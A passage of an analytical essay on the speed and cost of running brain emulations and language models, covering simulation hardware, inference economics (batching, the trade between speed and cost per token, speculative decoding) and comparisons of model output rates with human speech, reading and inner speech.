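No simulation has reproduced a mammal's thinking. The mouse model can't rewire its connections, so it can't learn as a mouse does. It also leaves out the chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond, and its sensory input is crude. Arkhipov stressed that building such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

The microcircuit doesn't perform any mental task either. Researchers check it by comparing statistics, such as how often neurons fire and how strongly their firing is correlated, with those of a reference simulation. Senk and colleagues report that the correlations stay the same even if every connection strength is replaced with the average for its type. A brain stores much of what it has learned in the differences between those strengths, so a simulation could pass these tests with its memories and skills erased. Adding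 learning would slow the model, because the computer would have to update the connections as it ran.

### Analogue chips that run thousands of times faster

Engineers at Heidelberg University eliminated the steps in BrainScaleS, a family of chips with a separate analogue circuit for each neuron. The circuit's voltage follows an equation like the one for the voltage across a neuron's membrane, but changes much faster. The physics of the circuit produces this voltage, so the chip doesn't have to calculate it. BrainScaleS-1 runs at 10,000 times real time, and BrainScaleS-2 at about 1,000 times.

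The drawback is that each module or chip has too few synapses for the full microcircuit. A BrainScaleS-1 module, made from a whole silicon wafer, has 196,000 neuron circuits but only 43 million synapses, a seventh of what the microcircuit needs. To make the model fit, researchers had to shrink it and change how its synapses worked. A BrainScaleS-2 chip has 131,072 synapses, and Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the full microcircuit would need more than 2,000 chips.

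Linking that many chips would bring back the communication problem. At 10,000 times real time, a one-millisecond delay between two neurons shrinks to a tenth of a microsecond, which is less than a modern network link takes to deliver a message. BrainScaleS is good evidence that neuron-like circuits can run thousands of times faster than neurons, but nobody has shown that a brain-sized network could run that fast.

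### What a human emulation would need

In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a human brain in real time. A network of simple spiking neurons would need about 10¹⁸ operations a second. Modelling the electrical activity along each neuron's branches would raise this to about 10²², and modelling the cell's chemistry as well would raise it to about 10²⁵. Most experts at a workshop that informed the roadmap expected an emulation to need a level of detail in this range.

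The mouse simulation roughly supports the middle estimate. Fugaku can do 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and the human cortex has about 21 billion neurons, about 2,300 times as many as the model. Multiplying Fugaku's speed by 2,300 for size and by 32 to reach real time gives about 3 × 10²² operations a second. The largest supercomputers can already do 10¹⁸, enough for the roadmap's simplest level, but communication delays might keep them from running it in real time.

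The State of Brain Emulation Report, a 2025 survey of the field, identifies a lack of experimental data as the main obstacle, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Nobody has recorded the activity of any animal's whole brain at the level of single neurons. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* lists such recordings, a map of the brain's wiring, and a digital model as the three requirements for an emulation. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain's wiring would cost $200–300 million and having people correct the resulting map would cost another $7–21 billion.

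According to the report, faithful models of brains with under a million neurons, such as those of fruit flies, are increasingly plausible, perhaps within a decade. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fruit fly's. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

### Speed as something to buy

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson imagines an economy in which emulations do almost all the work. He argues that the cost of running an emulation rises roughly in proportion to its speed over a wide range. The owner can halve the speed by having each processor take turns simulating twice as many neurons, or double it by giving each processor half as many. Hanson expects a typical emulation to run at about a thousand times human speed.

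Existing simulations follow this rule at low speeds. Kurth and colleagues found that the microcircuit sped up in proportion to the number of cores between 1 and 32. Between 32 and 64 the gain was even larger, probably because each added core brought more fast memory. But going from one server to two made the simulation only about 26% faster and used 45% more energy for each signal across a synapse. Going from four IPUs to eight made it slower. Extra speed therefore gets more expensive as communication takes up more of each step, and eventually adding hardware stops helping. For the microcircuit on today's digital hardware, the upper limit of Hanson's rule seems to be near 20 times real time.

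The four IPUs use about 12.6 joules to simulate each second of microcircuit activity. A human cortex has about 270,000 times as many neurons. At the same energy per neuron, simulating it in real time would take around 3.4 megawatts, not counting the links between more than a million chips. Under Hanson's rule, running it at a thousand times human speed would take 3.4 gigawatts, roughly the output of three nuclear reactors. Hanson's thousandfold figure describes an economy with much cheaper hardware, so it isn't a forecast for the first emulation.

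### Would the first emulation run at human speed?

Developers would have practical reasons to aim for human speed. They would want to talk with the emulation to find out whether it worked, and perhaps give it a robot body, which has to react in real time. SpiNNaker's designers chose real time as their target, and Senk and colleagues describe it as a psychologically important barrier for other teams. But the first emulation could still run slower or faster than a person. At 32 times slower, an hour's conversation would take more than a day, but the emulation could still show that it remembered its past and could solve problems.

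The starting speed depends largely on which obstacle developers overcome last. If they have a complete scan and are waiting for powerful enough computers, they will probably start the emulation as soon as they can run it at all, and it will be slow. If computers are ready long before the scan, the first emulation could have more computing power than it needs and run as fast as communication between chips allows. The second case is more likely given the 2025 report's view that data is the bottleneck. Even then, digital hardware would have to improve a great deal to run a whole human brain at the 22.7-fold speed that the microcircuit reaches today.

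## What it costs to make a language model generate faster

Language models face the same obstacle as brain simulations. Past a certain speed, the hardware spends more time moving data than calculating. Below that speed, a company can use the same chips to run many slow copies of a model or a few fast ones, but the fast ones cost more per token. If the extra cost is small, anyone who can afford a human-level AI can also afford a fast one.

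### Why each token takes so long

A chip has to read all of a model's weights from memory during every forward pass. An H100 chip can read 3.35 terabytes (trillion bytes) a second. If a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, reading them takes 20.9 milliseconds, so the chip can produce at most about 48 tokens a second for one copy of the model. Eight chips could each hold an eighth of the weights and read their shares at the same time, which would raise the limit to about 380 tokens a second, before counting the time the chips spend exchanging results.

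The calculations take far less time than reading the weights. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of 140 billion operations, and an H100 can do up to two million billion a second on one-byte numbers. At that rate, the arithmetic for a single copy takes 0.07 milliseconds, and the calculating circuits are idle for more than 99% of the pass.

Companies avoid this waste by processing requests in a *batch*, a set that goes through one forward pass together. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for every request in the batch. With about 300 requests, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. Each request still gets 48 tokens a second, but the chip generates more than 14,000 in total. Doubling the batch from there would halve the speed of each request and leave the total unchanged.

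In practice, larger batches slow everyone down well before that point. The chip stores intermediate results for all the text so far in a cache, which it has to read separately for each request. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) gives the example of Mistral Large 2, an open model whose weights take up 244 gigabytes. The cache for a 100,000-token request takes up 36 gigabytes, so with seven such requests in a batch, the chips spend about as long reading caches as reading weights. Texts of this length are common in large jobs. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026), an article from the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis, describes a benchmark based on real programming sessions in which the median input is 140,000 tokens.

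Processing more requests together slows many recent models for another reason. These models are *mixtures of experts*. Most of their weights are divided into groups, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Suppose each token uses one expert out of 32. A single request then needs only 1/32 of the experts' weights in each pass. If experts are assigned at random, 32 requests together need about 64% of those weights, and 100 need about 96%. Each new request therefore adds to the time spent reading weights, which slows all the other requests.

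These delays affect writing much more than reading. All the tokens of a prompt are available in advance, so a model can process them together, much like a large batch. Erdil estimates that input tokens should cost about a third as much as output tokens, which matched OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o in 2024. Reasoning tokens are output tokens, so thinking is slower and more expensive than reading.

### Trading eight copies for one that is four times as fast

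If messages between chips arrived without delay, a company could quadruple a model's speed each time it doubled the cost per token. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's paper of the same title, credits this rule to Jacob Steinhardt (2022).

The rule follows from how chips share a matrix multiplication. Engineers cut the matrix into square blocks and give one to each chip, which multiplies its block by the inputs for every request in the batch. Suppose the blocks and the batch are just large enough that arithmetic and data movement take the same time. Engineers then make each side of the block *k* times shorter and the batch *k* times smaller.

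The arithmetic on each chip is proportional to the block's height times its width times the batch size. Each of these shrinks by a factor of *k*, so the arithmetic falls by a factor of *k*³. The data that the chip has to move falls by only *k*², because the block's size depends on its height and width, and the inputs and outputs each depend on one of those dimensions and the batch size. Moving the data now takes longer than the arithmetic, so each multiplication takes 1/*k*² as long and every copy of the model runs *k*² times as fast. But each chip does 1/*k*³ as much arithmetic in 1/*k*² of the time, so its output per second falls by a factor of *k*.

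On a fixed set of chips, *k*³ copies can therefore be traded for one copy that is *k*² times as fast. With *k* = 2, a company trades eight copies for one that runs four times as fast, and each token costs twice as much. With *k* = 5, it trades 125 copies for one that runs 25 times as fast, and each token costs five times as much. Under Steinhardt's rule, the cost of a given amount of thinking rises in proportion to the square root of the speed, whereas under Hanson's rule for brain emulations it is the same at any speed.

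Steinhardt's rule assumes that the only limits are how fast chips calculate and how fast they and their network move data. It also assumes that there are plenty of chips and that every operation benefits from batching, though reading the caches doesn't. GPT-3's largest matrices are 12,288 numbers by 49,152. Split into blocks of 1,024 by 1,024, with one block per chip, one of these matrices would occupy 576 chips, and quadrupling the speed would take 2,304.

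The most problematic assumption is that operations have no fixed delays. The ideal calculation gives about one microsecond per multiplication on A100 chips, but Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives a minimum of 4.5 microseconds. Real chips therefore can't reach even the rule's starting point, let alone run *k*² times faster.

### Adding chips until the model slows down

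Erdil's 2025 paper puts the fixed delays back in. When several chips share a multiplication, each ends up with only part of every sum. They have to exchange these parts and add them together before the next multiplication can start. An ordinary layer has four multiplications in sequence, so a model with 80 layers needs 320 exchanges for every token. Erdil assumes at first that one message takes a microsecond, and that the number of chips in each exchange grows with the square root of the total number, *N*. If the batch is small enough that arithmetic isn't the bottleneck, this gives:

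time per token = layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√*N* − 1) + size of the weights ÷ (*N* × memory speed)

Adding chips reduces the time spent reading from memory but increases the time the chips spend exchanging data. The table gives the formula's results for the earlier 70-billion-weight model, which has 80 layers, with the same batch size throughout.

| Number of chips | Tokens per second without delays | Tokens per second with delays | Cost per token with delays (one chip = 1) |
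|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 | 1 |
| 8 | 383 | 264 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 766 | 310 | 2.5 |
| 64 | 3,063 | 208 | 14.7 |

The model is fastest on about 16 chips, where it generates about 310 tokens a second. With 64 chips, each token costs six times as much and takes longer to generate. Spending more on these chips therefore can't raise the model's speed above that limit, whereas Steinhardt's rule sets no upper limit on speed.

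From the formula, Erdil also derives the rule of thumb that a model's top speed falls with the square root of its size, so a model ten times as large runs at about a third of the speed. The shortest possible time per token grows with the cube root of the size of the weights and with the number of layers to the power of two thirds. Larger models also tend to have more layers, roughly in proportion to the fourth root of their size. Top speed rises only with the cube root of memory speed, so doubling memory speed makes a model about 26% faster, while halving the message delay would make it 59% faster.

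Measurements fit the square-root rule fairly well. Google's PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at their fastest. Scaling up from the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. Erdil cautions against giving this match too much weight, because the simple model behind the rule omits several effects that seem to cancel out.

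Tests of the open Pythia models in 2023 gave a similar result, with speed falling as size to the power of 0.6. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because each model ran on a single A100, with no delays from messages between chips. The smallest model, with 70 million weights, generated about 530 tokens a second. Memory speed alone would have allowed more than 10,000, so fixed overheads must have taken up most of the time. The largest, with 12 billion weights, generated 30 tokens a second, much closer to its memory limit. Between the two largest models, speed fell more steeply, as size to the power of about 0.7, so the exponent for a single chip depends on which model sizes are tested.

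### The most that money could buy

Erdil's full model adds the network's limited capacity, the time needed to start each operation, and the delays in Nvidia's standard communication software. Erdil uses it to find the fastest way to run a language model at each price. To find the speed that companies would offer, Erdil assumes that customers value a token more the faster it arrives. Prices and speeds in 2024 fitted the model if a token's value grew with roughly the cube of its speed, so that text arriving twice as fast was worth about eight times as much to customers.

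The next table shows the speeds that would suit customers who value speed slightly more than that (an exponent of four) and the highest speeds possible at any price. Both assume H100 chips at $2 an hour and a small model that drafts text for the large one, a technique explained below. The GPT-4 figures are based on an outside report of its design.

| Model | Good-value speed (tokens per second) | Cost per million tokens | Highest speed (tokens per second) |
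|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | $0.27 | 189 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 128 | $0.54 | 199 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | $1.10 | 215 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | $1.31 | 122 |
| GPT-4 | 61 | $4.53 | 106 |

Even when a whole group of chips runs a single copy, each model is only 1.6 to 2 times as fast as at the good-value setting. Erdil estimates that speed at a given cost rose by only about 25% per generation across three generations of Nvidia hardware.

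These limits depend on two delays: about four microseconds to start each operation and 6.8 microseconds to start each exchange. Erdil assumed that the second delay could not be eliminated. But both delays depend on the software as well as the chips, and programmers have since found ways around them. Without these workarounds, the owner of the first human-level AI could do little to speed it up on ordinary GPUs.

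### What SemiAnalysis measured

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a public benchmark of how fast different chips and programs serve open models. A full run uses close to 1,000 chips, according to Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*. In one configuration that Shan and colleagues chart, raising each user's speed about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens a second, cuts each chip's output about 30-fold, from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. Steinhardt's rule predicts a cut of about 3.2-fold. At the higher speed, the same hardware runs roughly 300 times fewer copies, compared with about 33 times fewer under the rule.

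More detailed figures show where the rule starts to fail. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on B300* gives figures for GLM-5, an open model with 744 billion weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, on the B300, a recent Nvidia chip. The weights are in a four-bit format, the serving program is SGLang, and each request has about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on GB200 NVL72* covers the same model on a system that links 72 chips. The losses below are the output per chip at each speed divided by the output per chip at the next speed.

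| Hardware | Tokens per second per user | Gain in speed | Measured loss of output | Loss by Steinhardt's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 30 to 50 | 1.67× | 1.29× | 1.29× |
| B300 | 50 to 75 | 1.50× | 1.46× | 1.22× |
| B300 | 75 to 100 | 1.33× | 1.35× | 1.15× |
| GB200 NVL72 | 75 to 100 | 1.33× | 2.03× | 1.15× |
| GB200 NVL72 | 100 to 150 | 1.50× | 4.16× | 1.22× |

At the slow end, the measured loss matches the rule because fixed delays are a small part of each pass. As the passes get shorter, the delays stay the same length and take up more of the time. The last step on the 72-chip system raises speed by 50% but cuts output by three quarters, and the cost per million tokens, counting input and output together, rises from $0.37 to $1.52.

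These curves also depend on how much work engineers have put into each setting. The 72-chip system produced less at 50 tokens a second than at 75. A physical limit wouldn't explain that, so most likely nobody had tuned the system for the slower speed.

### Software that removes the pauses

Shan and colleagues explain how far ordinary software falls short of what GPUs can do. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips can read 64 terabytes a second from memory. GLM-5 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it needs only some of its weights for each token, about 21 gigabytes in a four-bit format. Memory speed would therefore allow about 3,000 tokens a second for one user. The best result with conventional software was 256 tokens a second, on requests with about 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

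Conventional software runs a model as thousands of small programs, called kernels, one after another. Each kernel takes time to start and finish, and it writes its partial results to memory for the next one to read. TileRT, a newer program, compiles the whole model into a single kernel that stays on the chip while the model is writing. Some parts of the chip fetch data while others calculate or send messages. TileRT also gives the eight chips different jobs. In part of each layer, one chip selects which earlier text is relevant while the other seven process it.

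With TileRT, eight B200 chips generated 494 tokens a second for one user on the same kind of request, compared with 136 for the best conventional result in the same eight-bit format. That is about a third of the speed that memory would allow in that format, but well above the 215 tokens a second that Erdil had calculated for DeepSeek-V3, another large mixture of experts. Newer chips explain some of the difference from Erdil's figure, but a gain of 25% per generation is too small to explain most of it.

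The loss of total output from generating faster has also shrunk. On requests with 8,000 tokens of input, TileRT delivered 340 tokens a second to its user, while a conventional system delivered 154 to each of its users. TileRT's total output per chip was a third lower, a 1.5-fold loss for a 2.2-fold gain in speed, which is almost exactly what Steinhardt's rule predicts. The comparison mixes two kinds of chip and two number formats, so the close match may be a coincidence, but the comparison still suggests that much of the 30-fold loss comes from software.

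TileRT has serious limitations. Each group of chips that generates output serves only one request at a time. Programmers have to fit the software to each model by hand, and a change to the model's structure can undo much of that work. In August 2026 it supported only a few models, and the version of GLM-5 in these tests was already a generation old. Shan and colleagues write that coding agents speed up some of the tuning, but that new kinds of optimisation still need expert judgment.

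The first human-level AI may have a new structure, so its developers may start with software that isn't tuned for it. That software would probably improve quickly. Patel and colleagues found that the throughput of DeepSeek R1 on AMD's chips almost doubled in under two months, at the same speed per user. Nvidia claims a larger gain for its own software, which it says cut the cost of running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from $0.11 to $0.02 per million tokens in two months, at 100 tokens a second per user. Patel and colleagues saw almost no change on older, well-tuned chips, so the large gains seem to come early.

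### Getting more than one token from a pass

Another approach is to get several tokens from each pass. In *speculative decoding*, a small, fast model drafts a few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. It can do this because the draft, like a prompt, gives it all the tokens in advance. The large model accepts a token if it gives that token at least as high a probability as the small model did. Otherwise it accepts the token with a probability equal to its own probability divided by the small model's. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and chooses a replacement token itself. Erdil notes that the finished text has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone.

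The speedup depends on how often the large model accepts the draft. If it accepts each token with probability *a*, and the draft has *n* tokens, Erdil's formula for the average number of tokens per round is (1 − *aⁿ*) ÷ (1 − *a*). With four tokens and an acceptance rate of 80%, the average is 2.95. If the small model takes a tenth as long per token as the large one, the round takes as long as 1.4 ordinary passes, and text appears 2.1 times as fast. At an acceptance rate of 50%, the speedup falls to 1.3 times.

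Erdil measured rates of 70% to 90% between pairs of Llama models. For Llama 3.1 405B with 16-bit weights, he estimates that drafting raises the good-value speed from 35 to 71 tokens a second and the cost per million tokens from $6.54 to only $7.33. AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance*, which disputes a rival's benchmark, notes that the gain from a related method varies with the text and the configuration. A small model can easily guess the end of a stock phrase but may be much worse at guessing the decisive step in a proof, so the speedup could be smallest where the large model's thinking matters most.

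Diffusion language models start with a block of blank or random tokens and revise the whole block in each pass, instead of writing the tokens in order. If a block of 256 tokens took 32 passes, the model would produce an average of eight tokens per pass. Using fewer passes makes it faster but gives it fewer chances to correct mistakes. The method also doesn't remove the serial steps in a problem. If each step of an argument depends on the one before, the model may need at least one pass per step.

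### Smaller weights and faster memory

Developers can also store the weights less precisely, so that the chip has less to read. For Llama 3 70B, Erdil estimates a good-value speed of 83 tokens a second with 16-bit weights, 99 with eight-bit weights and 122 with four-bit weights. The cost per token falls by about two thirds over the same range. Too much rounding makes a model less accurate, so developers can't reduce the precision much further.

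Some companies build chips that keep the model's weights in on-chip memory, which is small but fast. Groq's chips hold only about 230 megabytes each, so a 70-gigabyte model needs more than 300 chips. Each chip reads its memory at up to 80 terabytes a second, 24 times as fast as an H100. By the cube-root rule, this should make a model about 2.9 times as fast. In 2024, Erdil found that Groq's service was two to three times as fast as the fastest service running on Nvidia's chips.

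Cerebras makes a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer that holds 44 gigabytes and reads them at 21,000 terabytes a second. At that rate, reading 70 gigabytes of weights would take 3.3 microseconds, which would allow 300,000 tokens a second. The reported speed of Llama-70B on Cerebras hardware is 1,500 tokens a second, or 0.5% of that, so reading the weights can't be what limits it. Building the weights into a chip's circuits would eliminate the reading, so that alone might not make a model much faster than it is on Cerebras.

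A company that buys specialised chips also commits itself to a particular mix of fast and slow service. Shan and colleagues point out that a company with GPUs can move them between the two from hour to hour as demand changes. Buying too many fast chips leaves expensive hardware idle, and buying too few means turning customers away. Even so, Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI and other leading developers are evaluating such hardware, because customers have shown they will pay extra for speed.

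A laboratory can design a model to generate faster before anyone chooses a chip, though it may have to give up some ability in return. Google's PaLM ran the two halves of each layer in parallel, which can cut the exchanges per layer from four to two. By Erdil's formula, a large model would be up to 59% faster if its designers either halved the exchanges or halved the number of layers and widened each one to keep the model the same size.

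### The price of one fast copy

Companies already sell the same model at different speeds. Anthropic offers a fast mode in Claude Code, its programming assistant. Xiaomi and Z.ai use TileRT for their fast versions, MiMo V2.5 Pro UltraSpeed and GLM-5.1 HighSpeed. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) argues that providers can offer fast modes without secret hardware by putting fewer requests in each batch. Since the chips cost the same per hour but serve fewer requests, the provider has to charge more for each token.

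The added cost of generating faster depends on the starting speed. On a B300, going from 30 to 100 tokens a second raises the cost of running GLM-5 from $0.16 to $0.41 per million tokens, about 2.6 times as much. On the 72-chip system, doubling the speed from 75 to 150 raises it from $0.18 to $1.52, or 8.4 times as much. Erdil inferred from the market in 2024 that customers would pay about eight times the price for double the speed. If that is still true, the second increase is roughly the most they would accept.

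The total for a single copy is still modest. SemiAnalysis puts the price of renting a B300 chip at $2.26 to $3.00 an hour, so the eight that TileRT needs to write 494 tokens a second would cost $18 to $24 an hour, which is less than many skilled workers earn. That figure doesn't include a share of the chips that process the prompts.

A human-level AI might be much larger than GLM-5. By Erdil's rules, a model ten times the size would have a top speed about a third as high and need about three times as many chips to reach it. That would mean about 160 tokens a second for $57 to $76 an hour. This estimate is rough because the rules describe models that use all their weights for every token, which GLM-5 doesn't. It also assumes software as well tuned as TileRT.

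At these prices, a laboratory could easily afford one fast copy for an important problem. But if it needed all its chips for other work, it would have to give up slower copies to run the fast one. On Shan and colleagues' curve for conventional software, running one copy at 260 tokens a second means giving up about 300 copies that each write 25 tokens a second.

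## Measured model speeds set against human reading, speech and inner speech

Commercial language models write about 40 to 1,500 tokens a second. How many times faster than a person that is depends on which human speed is used for comparison. People read about twice as fast as they talk, and psychologists' estimates of how fast people think in words differ by a factor of more than ten.

### How fast people speak, read and talk to themselves

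In a 2009 review, the psychologists Keith Rayner and Charles Clifton put normal speech at 120 to 200 words a minute and skilled reading at 250 to 350. The midpoints are 160 and 300. Listeners can follow a recording at twice the normal speed or more, so the pace of conversation seems to be limited more by how fast the speaker can pronounce words than by how fast the listener can understand them.

The French philosopher Victor Egger gave reasons in 1881 for expecting silent speech to be faster than speaking aloud. According to *What the neurocognitive study of inner language reveals about our inner space*, he pointed out that people talking to themselves don't have to move their tongues or stop for breath, and that they can leave words out because they don't have to explain what they already know.

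Inner speech that leaves no words out seems to be only slightly faster than talking. Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016), in *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, asked 20 adults to make up full sentences, some aloud and some silently, and to time themselves. The silent sentences were only slightly faster, which fitted the hypothesis that moving the lips and tongue takes time. Self-timing is not very precise, and Netsell and colleagues wanted physical measurements to confirm the result.

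The much higher figures for inner speech come from Korba's *The Rate of Inner Speech* (1990). Some writers on AI date this study to 2016, perhaps confusing it with the paper by Netsell and colleagues published in the same journal that year. Korba had people solve short verbal problems silently while he recorded the activity of their speech muscles. Afterwards they reported the clipped, incomplete words that had gone through their heads, then expanded them into a full statement of how they had solved the problem.

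Dividing each word count by the time spent on the problem gives two speeds, usually 380 words a minute for the clipped version and about 4,200 for the full one. At those rates, someone who solved a problem in three seconds would remember 19 words and need 210 to explain them.

Both numbers depend on people accurately remembering the words they said to themselves. The muscle recordings could show that something like speech was happening, but they couldn't be used to count the words. Nobody spoke at the speed of 4,200, even silently. That figure is based on full statements that people composed later, which may include steps they never consciously went through.

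There is still a case for using the 4,200 figure. A language model that writes out its reasoning in full does so before it reaches the answer, while Korba's volunteers did so only afterwards. If a person solves a problem with 19 clipped words and a model needs 210, the fair comparison is between the times they take, and by that measure the person is effectively working at 4,200 words a minute.

People may not manage that speed on hard problems. *Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015) describes Fernyhough's theory that inner speech is normally condensed but expands under stress or when a task is demanding. If the theory is right, Korba measured people near their fastest, because the problems were short. A researcher stuck on a difficult proof would talk herself through it in something closer to whole sentences, and closer to the speed of speech.

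### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister measured human speed in bits instead of words, and estimated that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A fast typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister found rates of the same order in tasks as different as memorising shuffled cards and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The senses, by contrast, take in something like a billion bits a second.

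The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in 2025 that this figure leaves out much of what a brain does, including the fast and mostly unconscious control of movement. The typist's 10 bits a second don't include the signals that keep her upright and steer each finger to its key.

A bigger problem for comparisons with AI is that the estimate counts only the results of thinking, not the thinking that produced them. A chess player who picks one of 32 equally plausible moves produces five bits whether she thinks for a second or an hour, so her measured speed falls the longer she thinks.

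For text, comparing bits per second amounts to comparing word counts. A model that writes 80 tokens a second produces about 60 words, or 300 characters. At one bit per character, that is 300 bits a second, 30 times the human rate. Dividing the model's roughly 3,600 words per minute by the typist's 120 gives the same ratio.

### One model speed, six multiples

A leading model in late 2026 typically generates 80 tokens a second, or 3,600 words a minute. The table divides that speed by several human speeds. The typing speed in the table, one word a second, is implied by Erdil's comparison of language models with typists. The speed of human thought, 600 words a minute, is an assumption from *AI 2027*.

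| Human yardstick | Words a minute | Speed multiple at 80 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | 60 | 60 |
| Speech | 160 | 22 |
| Reading | 300 | 12 |
| Inner speech as it occurs | 380 | 9.5 |
| Thought, as assumed in *AI 2027* | 600 | 6 |
| Inner speech expanded into full sentences | 4,200 | 0.9 |

The same model can be anywhere from slightly slower than a person to 60 times as fast, depending on the measure of human speed. The choice of measure matters more than the choice of model, because the highest and lowest measures differ by a factor of 70, while the fastest commercial model of 2026 is about 35 times as fast as the slowest leading one.

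The multiples below use Korba's estimate of 380 words per minute, which at least measures words that people produce while solving a problem. It is also close to the speeds of reading and listening, although it comes from only one old study. Typing speed is a poor measure of thought because most typists could compose faster than they type. Reading speed is a poor measure too, since readers take in words that someone else has already chosen.

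### How fast the leading models write

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a page of results from a company that tests commercial AI services, gives 45 to 49 tokens a second for the model that OpenAI released in September 2026. The speed hardly changes with the effort the user requests. But Artificial Analysis measured the same model at 54 tokens a second at other times, and once at 71. A provider can change the number of requests in each batch or move a model to different chips, so a measured speed depends on how the provider ran the service that week as much as on the model.

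Anthropic's models cover a similar range. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 tokens a second for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, with a fast mode about 2.5 times as fast, or roughly 130. *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, from the comparison site LLMBase, lists 97 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 143 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, both released in September. Later in the autumn, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* had Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra among the most capable models, so these speeds are for models slightly behind the newest ones.

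Faster output costs much more. In February 2026, the programmer Simon Willison calculated that long requests to Claude Opus 4.6 would soon cost $225 per million output tokens in fast mode, compared with $37.50 at normal speed. That is six times the price for about 2.5 times the speed, if this fast mode had the same speed advantage as Opus 5's.

Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.5. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* reports 78.1 tokens a second for the August 2026 version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token. Engineers using vLLM, an open-source program for running models, got 163 tokens a second from Qwen 3.5, which has 397 billion weights, when the hardware served only one request at a time.

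### The fastest services

In June 2026, MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) ranked 87 models using data from Artificial Analysis. Mercury 2, a diffusion model from Inception, was first at 1,075 tokens a second, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was second at 358.

By the autumn, Mercury 2 was no longer the only model this fast. A second table from LLMBase lists Celeris-1 at about 1,497 tokens a second and K2 Horizon at 1,067. The table below compares model speeds with Korba's 380 words a minute, starting with GPT-4 shortly after its release.

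| Model | Tokens a second | Words a minute | Multiple of inner speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (April 2023) | 8 | 370 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45–71 | 2,000–3,200 | 5–8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 | 2,400 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78 | 3,500 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97 | 4,400 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 143 | 6,400 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 222 | 10,000 | 26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 358 | 16,100 | 42 |
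| K2 Horizon | 1,067 | 48,000 | 126 |
| Mercury 2 | 1,075 | 48,400 | 127 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,497 | 67,400 | 177 |

The fastest models are much less capable than the leading ones. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several tests, LLMBase lists Celeris-1 at 6.3, K2 Horizon at 30.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 57.6. In an autumn edition of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, none of the four fastest models was among the four most capable. A human-level AI would have to come from the most capable models, so a multiple of 177 is weak evidence of how fast the first one would be.

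K2 Horizon is still a large model. Its full name, K2 Horizon 375B A23B, indicates 375 billion weights, with 23 billion used for each token. By Erdil's rule that top speed falls with the square root of size, a model as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro could run on the same hardware at about 500 tokens a second if all the weights count, or about 700 if only those used for each token do. These figures are rough because the rule wasn't meant for mixtures of experts, but they are six to nine times DeepSeek-V4-Pro's actual speed. This gap and TileRT's 494 tokens a second on GLM-5 both suggest that large models are slow mainly because providers choose a cheap setting.

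Chips designed for speed produce similar numbers. Cerebras reached 1,500 tokens a second on Llama-70B, about 178 times the speed of inner speech, but that model is fairly small by the standards of 2026. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that timed 30 combinations of model and provider every week for 90 days, reports 525 tokens a second for Cerebras on a Qwen 3 model with 235 billion weights, and 480 for Groq on Llama 4. These speeds would be around 60 times that of inner speech, on models several times larger than Llama-70B. The results deserve some caution, because the agency lists the Llama 4 model as having 405 billion weights, which is the size of the largest Llama 3.1.

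### Have the leading models become faster since 2023?

In early April 2023, GPT-4 wrote about 370 words a minute and GPT-3.5 about 1,200. In the test, each model counted upwards from one and was stopped after a set number of tokens. Fitting a line to the times for texts of different lengths separated the writing speed from the fixed delay at the start. GPT-4's speed was slightly below Korba's figure of 380 words a minute, and GPT-3.5's was about three times that figure.

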